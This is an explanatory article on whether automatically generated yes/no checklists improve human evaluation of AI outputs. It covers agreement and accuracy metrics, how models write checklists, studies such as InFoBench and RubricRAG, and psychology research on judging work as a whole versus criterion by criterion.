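# Whether automatically generated checklists improve human evaluation of AI outputs

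## What a generated checklist is and how its effect on reviewers would be measured

A generated checklist is a list of yes/no questions that a language model writes for judging a particular piece of work, usually the output of another language model. Developers use such judgements to compare models, train new ones and decide whether a product is ready. Models now do much of the judging, but developers still check the results against human verdicts, even though two people often disagree about the same text and either can miss a fault in a long one. A checklist replaces the broad question of whether an output is good with narrower questions that are easier to answer. Surgeons and pilots have used checklists written by people for decades, but a language model can write a new one for every request in seconds. It is less clear whether generated checklists help people judge better, because in most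 published tests another model answers the questions.

### One review, with and without a list

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 requests for testing how well models follow instructions. One calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten different customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must begin with the word "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number, and a two-sentence summary of the overall sentiment and main points must follow the ten reviews.

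Suppose a model's answer meets all of this except that the seventh review is two sentences long. A reviewer (here, a person who judges an AI output) reads the request and the answer, then gives a score. On the five-point scale that Qin and colleagues used, 5 means the answer fits the request perfectly and 4 means it has slight errors. A reviewer who misses the long review gives a 5, while one who spots it gives a 4, or perhaps a 3 if broken instructions annoy them. The score does not show which requirements the reviewer checked.

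With a list, the reviewer answers these questions before giving a verdict:

1. Does the text contain hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten customers?
3. Is every review one sentence long?
4. Are five positive and five negative?
5. Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number?
6. Does a summary follow the reviews?
7. Is the summary two sentences long?
8. Does it capture the overall sentiment and the key points?

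The answer to question 3 is no, because Qin and colleagues count even a small deviation as a failure. The reviewer will have counted the sentences, even if they still think the answer is good enough.

A subject expert wrote these eight questions and a second expert checked them. A generated checklist looks much the same. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write checklists for requests from the same collection. One request was to make an employee's email about a day off more professional, and the model's questions included whether the new version keeps a professional tone throughout and gives the date. The researchers compared 158 generated questions with 116 written by experts, and more than half appeared in both sets. The questions only the experts wrote tended to concern the output's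 format, while those only the model wrote often covered things the request did not mention. A generated checklist for the hotel request would probably resemble the one above, but omit a question or two and add some others.

Each question on a checklist is an item. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, a software library for generating and applying such lists, define a checklist as a set of yes/no questions $q_1, \ldots, q_n$, each of which may carry a weight $w_i$ from 0 to 100 for its importance. If $a_i$ is the answer to item $i$, then

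$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[a_i = \text{yes}]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where the bold 1 counts a yes as one and a no as zero. Without weights, the hotel answer has a pass rate of 7/8, or 0.875. If the item on sentence length weighs 20 and the others 100 each, the rate rises to about 0.97.

Getting from a pass rate to a verdict requires an aggregation rule, which turns the answers into a single decision. Given the same answers, "fail if any item fails" rejects the hotel answer and "pass at 80%" accepts it. If the person who asked for the reviews would have been happy with them, the strict rule has produced a false fail, which is a sound output that the checklist causes a reviewer to reject. The opposite problem is an omission, which is a fault or requirement that no item covers. For example, ten hotel reviews in nearly the same words would pass all eight items.

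A rubric is any written set of criteria for judging work, which makes it a broader category than a checklist. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) use a definition from education research, in which a rubric is a coherent set of criteria with descriptions of the performance levels for each. They distinguish holistic rubrics, which call for one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which assess each criterion separately. The five-point scale is holistic, while a checklist is an analytic rubric with only two levels, yes and no.

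### Questions, pre-filled judgements and critiques

A model can help a reviewer in other ways, and results for one kind of help may not apply to another. A checklist contains only questions, and the reviewer has to find the answers. A pre-filled judgement shows the model's own answer, such as a suggested label or a ticked box, for the reviewer to confirm or change. A written critique is a prose comment that points out supposed faults.

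Pre-filled judgements strongly influence people. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked paid annotators to label quotations from community conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination. In one arm of the experiment, annotators saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted. The five annotators of a quotation unanimously chose 8% of the model's labels without suggestions and 38% with the highlighting. A checklist offers no answers to copy, so any influence it has on reviewers must come mainly from changing what they look at.

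In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues reported that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained models to criticise code and warned that a critic can describe a bug that does not exist, which may lead a reviewer to make a mistake. A checklist item can be irrelevant or badly worded, but unlike a critique, it usually makes no claim that could be false.

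The border between a checklist item and a pre-filled judgement is not sharp. One of the prompts that Furuhashi and colleagues tried told the model to keep the expected answers in mind while writing its checklist items. For a request to differentiate $2x^2 + 5x$, this produced an item on whether the response arrives at $4x + 5$, which is the correct derivative. If the model had got the derivative wrong, the item would have passed the error to the reviewer, much as a pre-filled judgement does.

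In an experiment at Google DeepMind, the content of an aid affected how much it helped. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes how people checked the facts in AI-written sentences while seeing different parts of a fact-checking model's work. On the sentences about which the model was least confident, people were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with search results and quoted evidence. Aids that also showed the model's reasoning, judgements or confidence brought no significant gain over working alone. None of the nine aids was a checklist, so the result is little evidence of how well one would work, but it is a good reason to consider the three kinds of aid separately.

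### Accuracy, agreement and time

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a trusted reference label. Where the verdict is pass or fail, it has two components: the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer catches, $c$, and the share of sound outputs that the reviewer passes, $s$. If a fraction $p$ of the outputs is flawed, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,c + (1 - p)\,s$$

Overall accuracy can hide a change in the kinds of errors a reviewer makes. If 20 of 100 outputs are flawed, a reviewer who passes all of them is 80% accurate but catches no flawed outputs. If a strict checklist leads that reviewer to catch 16 of the flawed outputs but pass only 64 of the 80 sound ones, accuracy is still 80%. The checklist has stopped 16 flawed outputs and caused 16 false fails, and whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In many studies of AI evaluation, reviewers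 instead choose the better of two answers. This method gives a single accuracy figure, with 50% expected from guessing, and doesn't show false fails.

Agreement is how far separate reviewers give the same verdict. Plain percentages flatter reviewers who pass nearly everything, since they would often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two reviewers:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

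Here $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says pass. If both pass 80 of 100 outputs and they agree on 88, they would agree on 68 by chance, and kappa is 0.20/0.32, or about 0.63. If both pass 95 and they agree on 92, they would agree on 90.5 by chance, and kappa falls to about 0.16 even though they agree more often. Because kappa is sensitive to lopsided verdicts, *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in model judges, reports plain agreement among its human annotators alongside the chance-corrected figure.

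Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among reviewers, corrected for chance. It compares how much reviewers differ on the same output with how much they would differ if all the verdicts were shuffled among the outputs. A value of 1 means no disagreement, and 0 means no more agreement than shuffling would produce. Alpha works with any number of reviewers and with missing verdicts, and on a scale of scores it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Fleiss' kappa, which is related to Cohen's kappa, is another option when more than two reviewers each choose among categories.

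Qin and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement among three human experts who judged five models' answers to 50 requests. The measure covered whether the experts agreed on which of two models had done better, or that the two had tied. Kappa was 0.284 when the rankings came from overall scores and 0.532 when they came from the checklist items. This is a large rise in agreement among people, but they were using human-written checklists. The experts also always gave their overall scores before answering the items, so they had already read every answer once, and a second reading alone might have increased their agreement.

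The meaning of an agreement score also depends on where agreement is measured. *Consultation Checklists* (2022), which describes a protocol for people who check machine-written medical notes, reports alpha for single items, such as whether a fact is present and whether it is correct. Agreement was much higher than under an earlier protocol, although the two studies differed in their data and number of annotators. Two reviewers can answer every item the same way and still reach different verdicts if they don't share an aggregation rule. Huynh and colleagues instead measure agreement between people and a model judge, a language model that judges in a person's place. Developers can use this to judge how well the model can stand in for people, whether or not the people were right. Closer agreement doesn't guarantee better verdicts, since reviewers can come to share a mistake. In *Agreement Without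 Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics brought model judges closer to one another but no closer to humans.

Time per review is the simplest measure, but it has the least useful evidence. The three experts in *InFoBench* spent a total of 24 hours on 250 answers, just under two minutes per expert per answer, and harder requests took twice as long as easy ones. Measuring the checklist's effect on time would require the same figure for experts working without it. Studies of pre-filled judgements compare times with and without help, and they disagree. Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators of the New York quotations took about 54 seconds per quotation unaided and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer once the researchers hid the model's labels.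 A checklist only adds to what a reviewer must read, so it should slow a conscientious reviewer down unless it saves them from working out the requirements themselves.

### A comparison with four groups

An experiment that could settle the question would need four groups of reviewers judging the same outputs: one with no checklist, one told only to be careful, one with a checklist written by a person, and one with a generated checklist. Researchers should randomly assign each reviewer to a single group, because someone who has just used a checklist can't forget it when judging the next output without one.

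Without a group that has no list, a study can't show whether either list is better than none. In *RubricBench*, for example, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people judge with human-written and with generated lists but never unaided. The careful-instruction group is needed because a checklist both supplies criteria and makes people slow down and reread. If one sentence of instruction helps as much as the checklist, the items themselves add nothing. Jain and colleagues had an unaided group and nine aided ones, but none that received only such an instruction.

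If an experiment leaves out the human-written list, a disappointing result for the generated one could mean either that checklists don't suit the task or that the model chose the wrong items. *PanCanBench* (2026), which tested 22 models on questions about pancreatic cancer, gives some reason to suspect the items. Average scores were 17.9 points higher under AI-generated rubrics than under human-curated ones, and the best model reached 95.2%, though the models' ranking barely changed. These scores don't measure human reviewers' accuracy, but a list that almost every answer satisfies is unlikely to help a person catch faults. An experiment with no generated list, however good, is evidence about checklists in general, and most of the evidence from medicine and aviation is of this kind.

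All four groups need reference labels that don't depend on any checklist. Qin and colleagues report an accuracy of 84% for crowd workers and 89% for GPT-4, but their reference was the majority vote of experts who had answered the same items. This test can't detect a fault that no item covers, because the experts and the crowd workers both miss it and all count as correct. Reference labels are also unreliable when people make them with a model's help. When Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of unaided annotators, its average F1 was 0.47, on a scale where 1 means that the model found all the right labels and no wrong ones. Its average F1 rose to 0.79 when the annotators had seen its suggestions.

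As a precaution, human annotators in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) write their own rubric and grade the answer with it before they see the automated rubric or its scores. This keeps the machine's criteria out of the label, but the label still depends on the annotator's own list, which could favour the groups with lists in the four-group experiment. Better references would be experts who judge at length without a list, tests that run the code, or faults that the experimenters planted.

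The groups would also have to be large. Jain and colleagues had about 72 people in each, and their gain of four points was significant by only a modest margin (p = 0.023). Two or three annotators, the usual number in this field, could not detect an effect of that size. Practice also matters. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy across the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence display no longer helped on the hard ones. A trial that lasts an afternoon may therefore measure only how a checklist affects beginners.

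Three views of generated checklists imply different results for such an experiment. If the lists help, reviewers who have them should do better than both groups without a list. If the lists help only when their criteria are right, reviewers should do well with good items and worse than unaided reviewers with bad ones. If the lists narrow what reviewers look for, even a group with good items should miss more of the faults that no item covers.

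## How a model writes a checklist

How well a generated checklist fits a task depends on what developers show the model and what they do with its first draft. Zhou and Tan designed *AutoChecklist* around three steps that published methods share: a generator writes the items, optional refiners tidy them, and a scorer answers them and calculates a result. The scorer is usually a model judge. A person could use the same checklist, but one that suits a model may be far too long for a person.

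### From a request to a verdict

The simplest generator is a single prompt. Furuhashi and colleagues give the model a request and tell it to analyse the request before writing any items. Each item must take a yes or no answer, with yes always meaning success. The list should cover everything directly relevant and nothing else, and items should reuse the request's wording where they can. They also tried the prompt from TICK, a method Cook and colleagues published in 2024. It is very similar, but it suggests two to eight items and explicitly allows criteria that the request never mentions, if they make sense for that kind of task. This lets the model add useful items, but it can also add requirements that nobody asked for.

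The model then has to split the request into single requirements. If one item asks whether an email is short and polite, a reviewer who finds it polite but long has no correct answer, and two reviewers may answer differently. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline for generating rubrics, therefore has the model write items that each test one requirement, have a clear pass condition and make sense without the other items. Because a first draft often leaves things out, a later step breaks the request into requirements, marks each as covered, partly covered or uncovered, and has the model write items for the gaps. A prompt in *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) has a separate category of "hard rules" for whatever the request states outright, such as a length or a name, and allows topic-specific details only where a hard rule requires them.

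Longer lists tend to contain duplicate items. If the result is a pass rate, a duplicate counts the same fault twice. If any failed item fails the output, a duplicate gives the reviewer a second chance to reject a sound output by mistake. *AutoChecklist* converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups items with similar embeddings and has a model merge them. Its other refiners can remove items that are too general or too specific, or that a model can't apply reliably. In *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), people who inspected automatically filtered lists still often wanted to remove another question or two for each quality, mostly because of overlap. Removing those questions barely changed a model judge's scores.

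Some methods then give the items different weights. Tkachenko and colleagues have the model label each item critical, major or minor, which makes it worth 5, 3 or 1 points. Lee and colleagues instead count all items equally, so 15 yeses out of 20 give a score of 0.75. Other rubrics also list faults that lose points. The score is then the points earned minus the points lost, divided by the most points an answer could earn. An answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the faults scores 1, and an answer that loses more points than it earns scores below zero.

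How a checklist's answers are combined into a verdict can matter more than how its items are worded. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had a model write checklists for reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. A model judge passed only 5.6% of the correct reports when a single no was enough to fail one. With the same answers, 69.4% passed if one no was allowed. The pass rate under the stricter rule was still 5.6% after a model had reworded the items in three rounds.

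### What the model sees

Zhou and Tan sort generators into five families. Direct and contrastive generators write a new list for every request, while deductive, inductive and interactive ones write one list for each type of task.

A direct generator works from the request and sometimes a reference answer. TICK uses only the request, while a method called RocketEval also uses a reference answer. The model can turn facts from a good reference answer into items that a reviewer without subject knowledge could check. But an equally good answer that takes another approach may then fail, and any mistake in the reference can end up in the checklist.

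A contrastive generator works from sample outputs of different quality and writes items that separate the better ones from the worse ones. *Rubricon* is an elaborate relative of this approach. In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote five draft lists for each request after seeing sample answers from a strong model. A model judge applied every draft to five answers from the strong model, which was also GPT-5.1, and three from Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. For each item $c$, Tkachenko and colleagues calculate

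$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of strong answers} - \text{pass rate of weak answers}$$

An item that every answer passes has an $e(c)$ of zero and doesn't help distinguish between them. A negative value suggests that the item rewards the wrong thing. The pipeline keeps the draft checklist with the highest average $e(c)$, then looks for omissions. In one step, the model writes an answer designed to satisfy every item so far, and another model call, which is given the answer but not the checklist, looks for anything missing. Finally, the pipeline deletes items with an $e(c)$ below −0.10 and any that an evasive or weak answer could pass.

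The stronger model usually writes the better answers, but it can do worse on a particular requirement. If it often exceeds a word limit and the weak model doesn't, the pipeline would delete the item on length even though the request set the limit. Overall, the extra steps helped. The researchers had a model judge score eight new answers to each request, once with the generated list and once with an expert's rubric, and compared the two rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.359 for first drafts, 0.408 after one round of additions and deletions, and 0.428 after two. That is still far from a perfect correlation of 1, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the lists.

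Deductive generators start from general criteria written by people. For *CheckEval*, people choose a quality such as fluency and divide it into parts such as grammar and readability. Lee and colleagues tried having a model do this, but it confused related qualities such as coherence and fluency. The starting questions are simple, for example whether every word is spelled correctly. A model then broadens them (are all the sentences complete?) or makes them more detailed (are the names of people and places spelled correctly?), and filters the results. A reviewer can use the list on any summary, but it doesn't cover what a particular summary should say.

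Inductive generators turn a collection of comments, such as user feedback, into general checklist items. Interactive generators use think-aloud remarks that people and models produce while evaluating something.

Zhou and Tan tested several of these families with GPT-5 as the judge. They used 100 requests, each with one answer that people had preferred and one they had rejected. With lists written from the request alone, the preferred answer scored higher 75 times, lower 10 times and the same 15 times. Contrastive lists did about as well, with 70, 16 and 14. Zhou and Tan also scored 100 replies that authors had written to their peer reviewers. Only scores from the deductive and inductive lists significantly predicted whether the reviewer later changed the paper's rating. Writing a new list for every case is therefore not always an advantage, although 100 replies from one conference are a small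 sample.

### One request, two lists

The items a model writes depend on the material it is given. For example, suppose a building manager wants a notice telling residents that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 am to 1 pm while plumbers replace a valve. The notice must be under 80 words and say what residents should do beforehand.

A direct generator has only this request. A contrastive generator also has two sample notices, both polite and both correct about the day, time and reason. The better sample tells residents to store some water and to close their taps, so that nothing floods when the supply returns. The worse one is 95 words long, tells residents to "plan accordingly", includes an invented phone number and has a blank where the sender's name should be. The two lists might look like this:

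| From the request alone | From the request and two samples |
|---|---|
| Does the notice say that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 am to 1 pm? | |
| Does it give the reason? | |
| Is it under 80 words? | Is it under 80 words? |
| Does it say what residents should do beforehand? | Does it tell residents to store water? |
| | Does it tell them to close their taps? |
| Is the tone polite? | |
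| | Is it free of contact details that the manager did not supply? |
| | Is it free of blanks that someone still has to fill in? |

The second list has no item on the date because both samples got it right. A later notice that wrongly says Thursday could therefore pass all five of its items, while the first list would catch the mistake. A generous reviewer using the first list might accept "plan accordingly", but the phrase clearly fails the second. The second list could also wrongly fail a notice that tells people to shower early and fill the kettle, which is good advice but does not mention taps. Adding the first list's explicit requirements to the second would restore the date, which is the purpose of the coverage step in *Rubricon*.

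### Rubrics retrieved from similar requests

Rubrics that people wrote for similar requests are another possible source of checklist items. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested whether such rubrics help a model write new ones that resemble those of experts. The tests used HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI with rubrics by physicians, and ResearchRubrics, which has 101 requests for in-depth research. Both use statements with points attached instead of questions, but each statement gets a yes or no answer, so it works like a checklist item.

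The generator was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model. In the zero-shot condition, it received instructions and the request, but no examples. For HealthBench, the instructions were to act as a physician and write criteria based only on the conversation and what matters clinically. In the few-shot condition, it also received human rubrics for randomly chosen requests. *RubricRAG* replaced the random examples with rubrics for the most similar requests, which it found by comparing embeddings. The model received 20 example rubrics for HealthBench and 5 for ResearchRubrics.

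To measure the match, another model compared every generated criterion with every human one and rated how close they were in meaning, from 0 to 9. Dividing by 9 puts the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the best rating for each human criterion gives recall, $R$, which shows how much of the expert's rubric the model covered. Averaging the best rating for each generated criterion gives precision, $P$, which falls when the model adds criteria that the expert did not have. The final score combines them:

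$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Method | HealthBench, 300 conversations | HealthBench, hard subset | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.521 | 0.474 | 0.514 |
| Random examples | 0.548 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Retrieved examples, with reasoning | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.523 |
| Retrieved examples, without reasoning | 0.567 | 0.523 | 0.576 |

Retrieval gave the best scores, but the gain from it is smaller than the difference between the first and last rows. The zero-shot and random-example conditions let the model reason before writing. When the model reasoned in both example conditions, retrieved examples beat random ones by only about 0.01 on HealthBench and 0.02 on ResearchRubrics. Most of the HealthBench improvement over zero-shot therefore came from giving the model any human rubrics, even random ones.

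Retrieval also reduced the share of human criteria that were missed, from 56% with zero-shot rubrics to 41%. A human criterion counts as missed if its similarity to every generated criterion is below 0.2. The share of generated criteria with no human counterpart fell from 56% to 42%. Dhole and Agichtein call these hallucinations, although a criterion that the physicians left out may still be sensible. Redundancy got worse, as the share of pairs of generated criteria that were too similar rose from 13% to 17%.

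One HealthBench conversation illustrates these figures. A woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric gives points for telling her to arrange a transfer with the staff, and for explaining what to do if she bleeds heavily or the umbilical cord comes out first. The zero-shot rubric covers urgency, transfer and warning signs, but only in general terms. With retrieval, the model adds criteria on preparing for transport and monitoring the mother and baby while they wait. The resulting rubric still doesn't mention the umbilical cord, and several of its criteria overlap on the need for transfer.

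The zero-shot rubric also has a serious scoring error. Five of its criteria carry positive points that total 17. The other five also describe good behaviour, such as not playing down the urgency, but carry negative points that total −17, so an answer that does everything right meets all ten criteria and scores zero. Such errors may explain why answers written by physicians averaged −0.035 under zero-shot rubrics and 0.366 under rubrics the physicians wrote. The rule that "yes" always means success would prevent this error if the model followed it.

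Dhole and Agichtein then checked whether a model judge gave similar scores with the generated rubrics and the physicians' rubrics. Across the 300 conversations, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 for zero-shot rubrics, 0.466 with random examples, and 0.495 or 0.545 with retrieval, depending on whether the model reasoned first. They also trained the generator directly on human rubrics. Its wording became closer to the experts', but its match in meaning on the 300 conversations fell to 0.481, below the zero-shot score for meaning.

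Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price et al., 2026) applied the same measure to three recent generators, including Anthropic's Opus 5, on 105 HealthBench conversations. The generators were given only the conversation, and their $F_1$ scores were still around 0.5. Scores fell as low as 0.1 with stricter instructions about what counts as a match, so the absolute numbers mean little. A perfect score is also unrealistic, because two physicians writing separately would not produce identical rubrics.

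### Length, specificity and self-refinement

Furuhashi and colleagues varied the length of their checklists by asking for 0.5 or 1.5 times as many items as the baseline prompt had produced. For the *InFoBench* requests, the short, baseline and long checklists averaged 2.5, 4.9 and 7.3 items. The longer lists could be more concrete. For a request about productivity while working from home, the baseline list covered whether the suggestions were clear and actionable, while the longer one covered setting goals or prioritising tasks.

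Extra items can catch more faults, but they also create more chances for a false fail. If each of ten items wrongly fails 5% of sound outputs, the errors are independent, and an output must pass every item, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of sound outputs will pass. Asgari and colleagues saw a similar effect when a model judge used generic checklists to assess whether answers and summaries were faithful to their sources. Going from three items to ten reduced the share of faithful responses that passed from 77.5% to 41.2%, while the share of unfaithful ones caught rose only from 92.5% to 95.0%. A longer list did not have this drawback in their security task, where increasing a human-written list from two items to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52% to 100% without failing any more correct reports. The person who wrote that list knew which findings the reports should contain,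 which made good items much easier to write.

A long checklist is more of a burden for a human reviewer than for a model. After one round, *Rubricon* lists averaged 27 items. When Lee and colleagues had three people apply their checklists to 20 summaries, each person gave roughly 100 answers per summary, or about 2,000 in total. Few developers could have people do this much work for routine reviews.

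Specific items leave less to the reviewer's judgement. Skalnes and colleagues compare a criterion on whether an answer includes all the relevant clinical facts with one on whether it gives an acetaminophen dose for someone who weighs 50 kg. A reviewer has to know the relevant facts to apply the first, but only has to look for a dose to apply the second. Dhole and Agichtein found that model judges were better at telling physicians' answers from deliberately poor ones when the judges used rubrics that people had written for the particular conversation. Broader rubrics often produced ties because both answers met the criteria. The poor answers were easy to detect, however, since a model had written them to satisfy rubrics for unrelated conversations. Specific items can also exclude a valid answer that the model did not account for when it wrote the checklist.

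In self-refinement, a model tries to improve its checklist without new information. In the version Furuhashi and colleagues tested, the model rates each item from 1 to 5, explains the ratings and rewrites the list. The average number of items stayed at 4.9, and the list for the request to differentiate $2x^2 + 5x$ barely changed. None of their six ways of generating a checklist was best for every judge and task. Tkachenko and colleagues argue that self-criticism has limited value because models judge their own rubrics poorly, which is why their pipeline also uses the scores of sample answers.

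### Before or after seeing the output

A model can write a checklist before or after it sees the output under review. A checklist written beforehand applies the same standard to every answer to a request, so developers can use it to compare models. However, the model writing it has to predict what might go wrong. It is unlikely to include an item on an invented phone number unless it has seen a model invent one.

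*CriticGen* (2026) describes the opposite approach, in which a model writes criteria after seeing the question and the answer. The criteria concern faults that this particular answer might have. They use a scale from 0 to 5, so they form a rubric rather than a checklist. A yes/no list made this way could direct a reviewer to a suspicious claim that a general list would miss. But two answers to the same question would get different lists, so their pass rates would not be comparable. The items would also hint at the model's assessment of the answer, which brings the list closer to a pre-filled judgement. If the model misses a fault, the list may draw the reviewer's attention away from it.

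A checklist can draw on past outputs and still be fixed in advance. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models tend to describe a good answer in general terms, while a judge needs criteria that separate two similar answers. They showed a model many pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other, had it propose criteria that told the two apart, and collected these criteria in a shared bank. For a new request, a small program selects six criteria from the bank without seeing any of the answers. On *RubricBench*, where the task is to pick the answer that people preferred, a model judge was right 59.0% of the time with lists it wrote itself, 82.8% with criteria from the bank and 83.1% with human-written rubrics. The largest remaining gap was on safety questions, where the judge was right 83.8% of the time with the bank and 92.5% with the human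 rubrics. Sun and colleagues attribute this gap to rare but important distinctions, such as when a model should refuse a request.

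## The case that generated checklists improve human review

The argument for giving generated checklists to human reviewers has four premises. The first is that reviewers disagree partly because they apply different standards. The second is that a small yes/no judgement is easier to make well than one overall score. The third is that a list helps reviewers remember requirements they would otherwise forget. The fourth is that a model can write such a list cheaply for every task. If all four are true, reviewers with a generated list should agree more often and make fewer mistakes. The second premise, that people judge better when they break a judgement into parts, matters most, and psychologists have tested it directly.

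### Different standards

Two reviewers can use the same scale and mean different things by a 4. The three experts in *InFoBench* had a written description of every point on their five-point scale, yet the kappa for agreement between their overall scores was only 0.284.

Even when a quality is defined, reviewers may not all follow the definition. Lee and colleagues tested their checklists on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that people had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. SummEval defines fluency as having no formatting problems, capitalisation errors or ungrammatical sentences, but Lee and colleagues found that raters often cared more about how easy the summary was to read. Separate checklist items on grammar and capitalisation would at least make it obvious when a reviewer departs from the definition.

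Furuhashi and colleagues removed items one at a time from generated checklists and recorded whether a model judge's scores moved closer to human scores or further away. They then read 102 of the items that had moved the judge's scores away from the human scores. More than 85% looked like sound criteria, and 77% of those matched criteria that people had written for the same requests. The researchers suspect that the human scores were inconsistent, but the judge was a small model and may have answered sound checklist questions incorrectly.

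Low agreement can also have a cause that no checklist would remove. In a simple model of reviewing,

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is how much the outputs really vary in quality and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variation that reviewers add through mistakes and differing standards. If both equal 1, reliability is 0.5. If the reviewers then see only the best outputs, so that $\sigma_q^2$ falls to 0.1, reliability drops to 0.09 even though they judge exactly as before. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, raise this problem in response to a study of grant review that had found no agreement at all. The reviewers in that study had seen only top-quality proposals. Answers from several strong language models may be just as close in quality, in which case a low kappa says little about the reviewers' standards.

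### One judgement or several

The US National Institutes of Health once refused to have reviewers rate each criterion of a proposal separately, because nobody had tested the method on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) tested it at scientific conventions, where people either gave a presentation one overall rating or rated it on five criteria. In four of six sessions, people who rated the criteria separately agreed more closely with each other. The difference was significant in three of those sessions and across all six combined. A second experiment, with posters, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant.

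Simple averaging could account for some of this gain. If a reviewer makes $k$ separate ratings, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\text{error variance of the average} = \sigma^2 \, \frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}$$

Averaging five ratings with unrelated errors reduces the variance to a fifth of $\sigma^2$. If the reviewer's general impression influences every rating and $\rho$ is 0.5, the variance falls only to three fifths of $\sigma^2$. Arkes and colleagues found that the separate ratings varied less than the overall ones in 35 of 43 sessions, as averaging would predict.

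Averaging across checklist items cancels careless slips but not a misunderstanding that affects every item. It helps only if the aggregation rule uses something like a pass rate, and not if a single failed item decides the verdict.

Averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010), people evaluated colleges in two experiments and job applicants in a third. The combined separate ratings reflected the colleges' listed characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did. They also came closer to the ranking the same people produced by comparing colleges in pairs, although a follow-up found this advantage with 10 colleges but not with 60.

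Participants in all three experiments nevertheless preferred to give overall ratings. The experiments tested one possible reason, that overall ratings make it easier for people to be swayed by appealing considerations that shouldn't count. Separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics. A checklist might therefore help a reviewer who likes an answer's confident tone judge it more fairly. But a reviewer who dislikes checklists might choose a verdict first and then fill in the items to match.

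The evidence on accuracy is less favourable. In *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses*, 115 workers rated their own jobs twice on 13 scales. Workers agreed with each other more when a formula combined their separate judgements than when they made the overall judgement themselves. But the workers' own overall judgements were just as consistent over time. They also matched the ratings of supervisors and professional job analysts just as well, and those ratings are the study's closest equivalent to reference labels.

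Psychologists therefore have reasonable evidence that rating each criterion separately improves agreement between raters, and weaker evidence that it improves accuracy. Most of these studies used graded ratings on a few fixed criteria. *InFoBench* extends the finding on agreement to yes/no questions and AI outputs, because its experts agreed more closely when they answered separate questions than when they gave overall scores. However, they always gave the overall scores first, which may have affected the result.

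Sadler, in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues against breaking up a judgement of a student's work into separate criteria, because doing so fails to capture how the work's qualities combine and can distort the grade. An essay can satisfy every criterion and still be dull, or break one for good reason. On this view, an assessor should judge the work as a whole, and the theory behind explicit grading schemes is weaker than people usually suppose.

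Lee and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness of yes/no items. If the first half of a long answer is clear and the second half is muddled, neither yes nor no fits an item on clarity. They also found that very poor chat replies could fail nearly every item on whether the reply used the facts supplied, which made it hard to tell a bad reply from a worse one. A graded scale did better in that case.

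A yes/no format also doesn't make a vague question precise. One of the simpler requests in *InFoBench* is for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one item on its checklist is whether the questionnaire is helpful for that purpose. Qin and colleagues say that people find it difficult to agree on what "helpful" means. Two reviewers who would have scored the response differently can just as easily answer this item differently.

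### Forgotten requirements

Some requests contain more requirements than a reviewer can keep in mind comfortably. The harder half of the *InFoBench* collection averages 6.3 requirements per request, compared with 2.7 in the easier half. When Qin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge six models from 2023 on the full collection, all six did worst on requirements about numbers and language, such as a word count or a particular style of English. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, but a reviewer can easily miss one in a fluent answer unless something prompts them to check.

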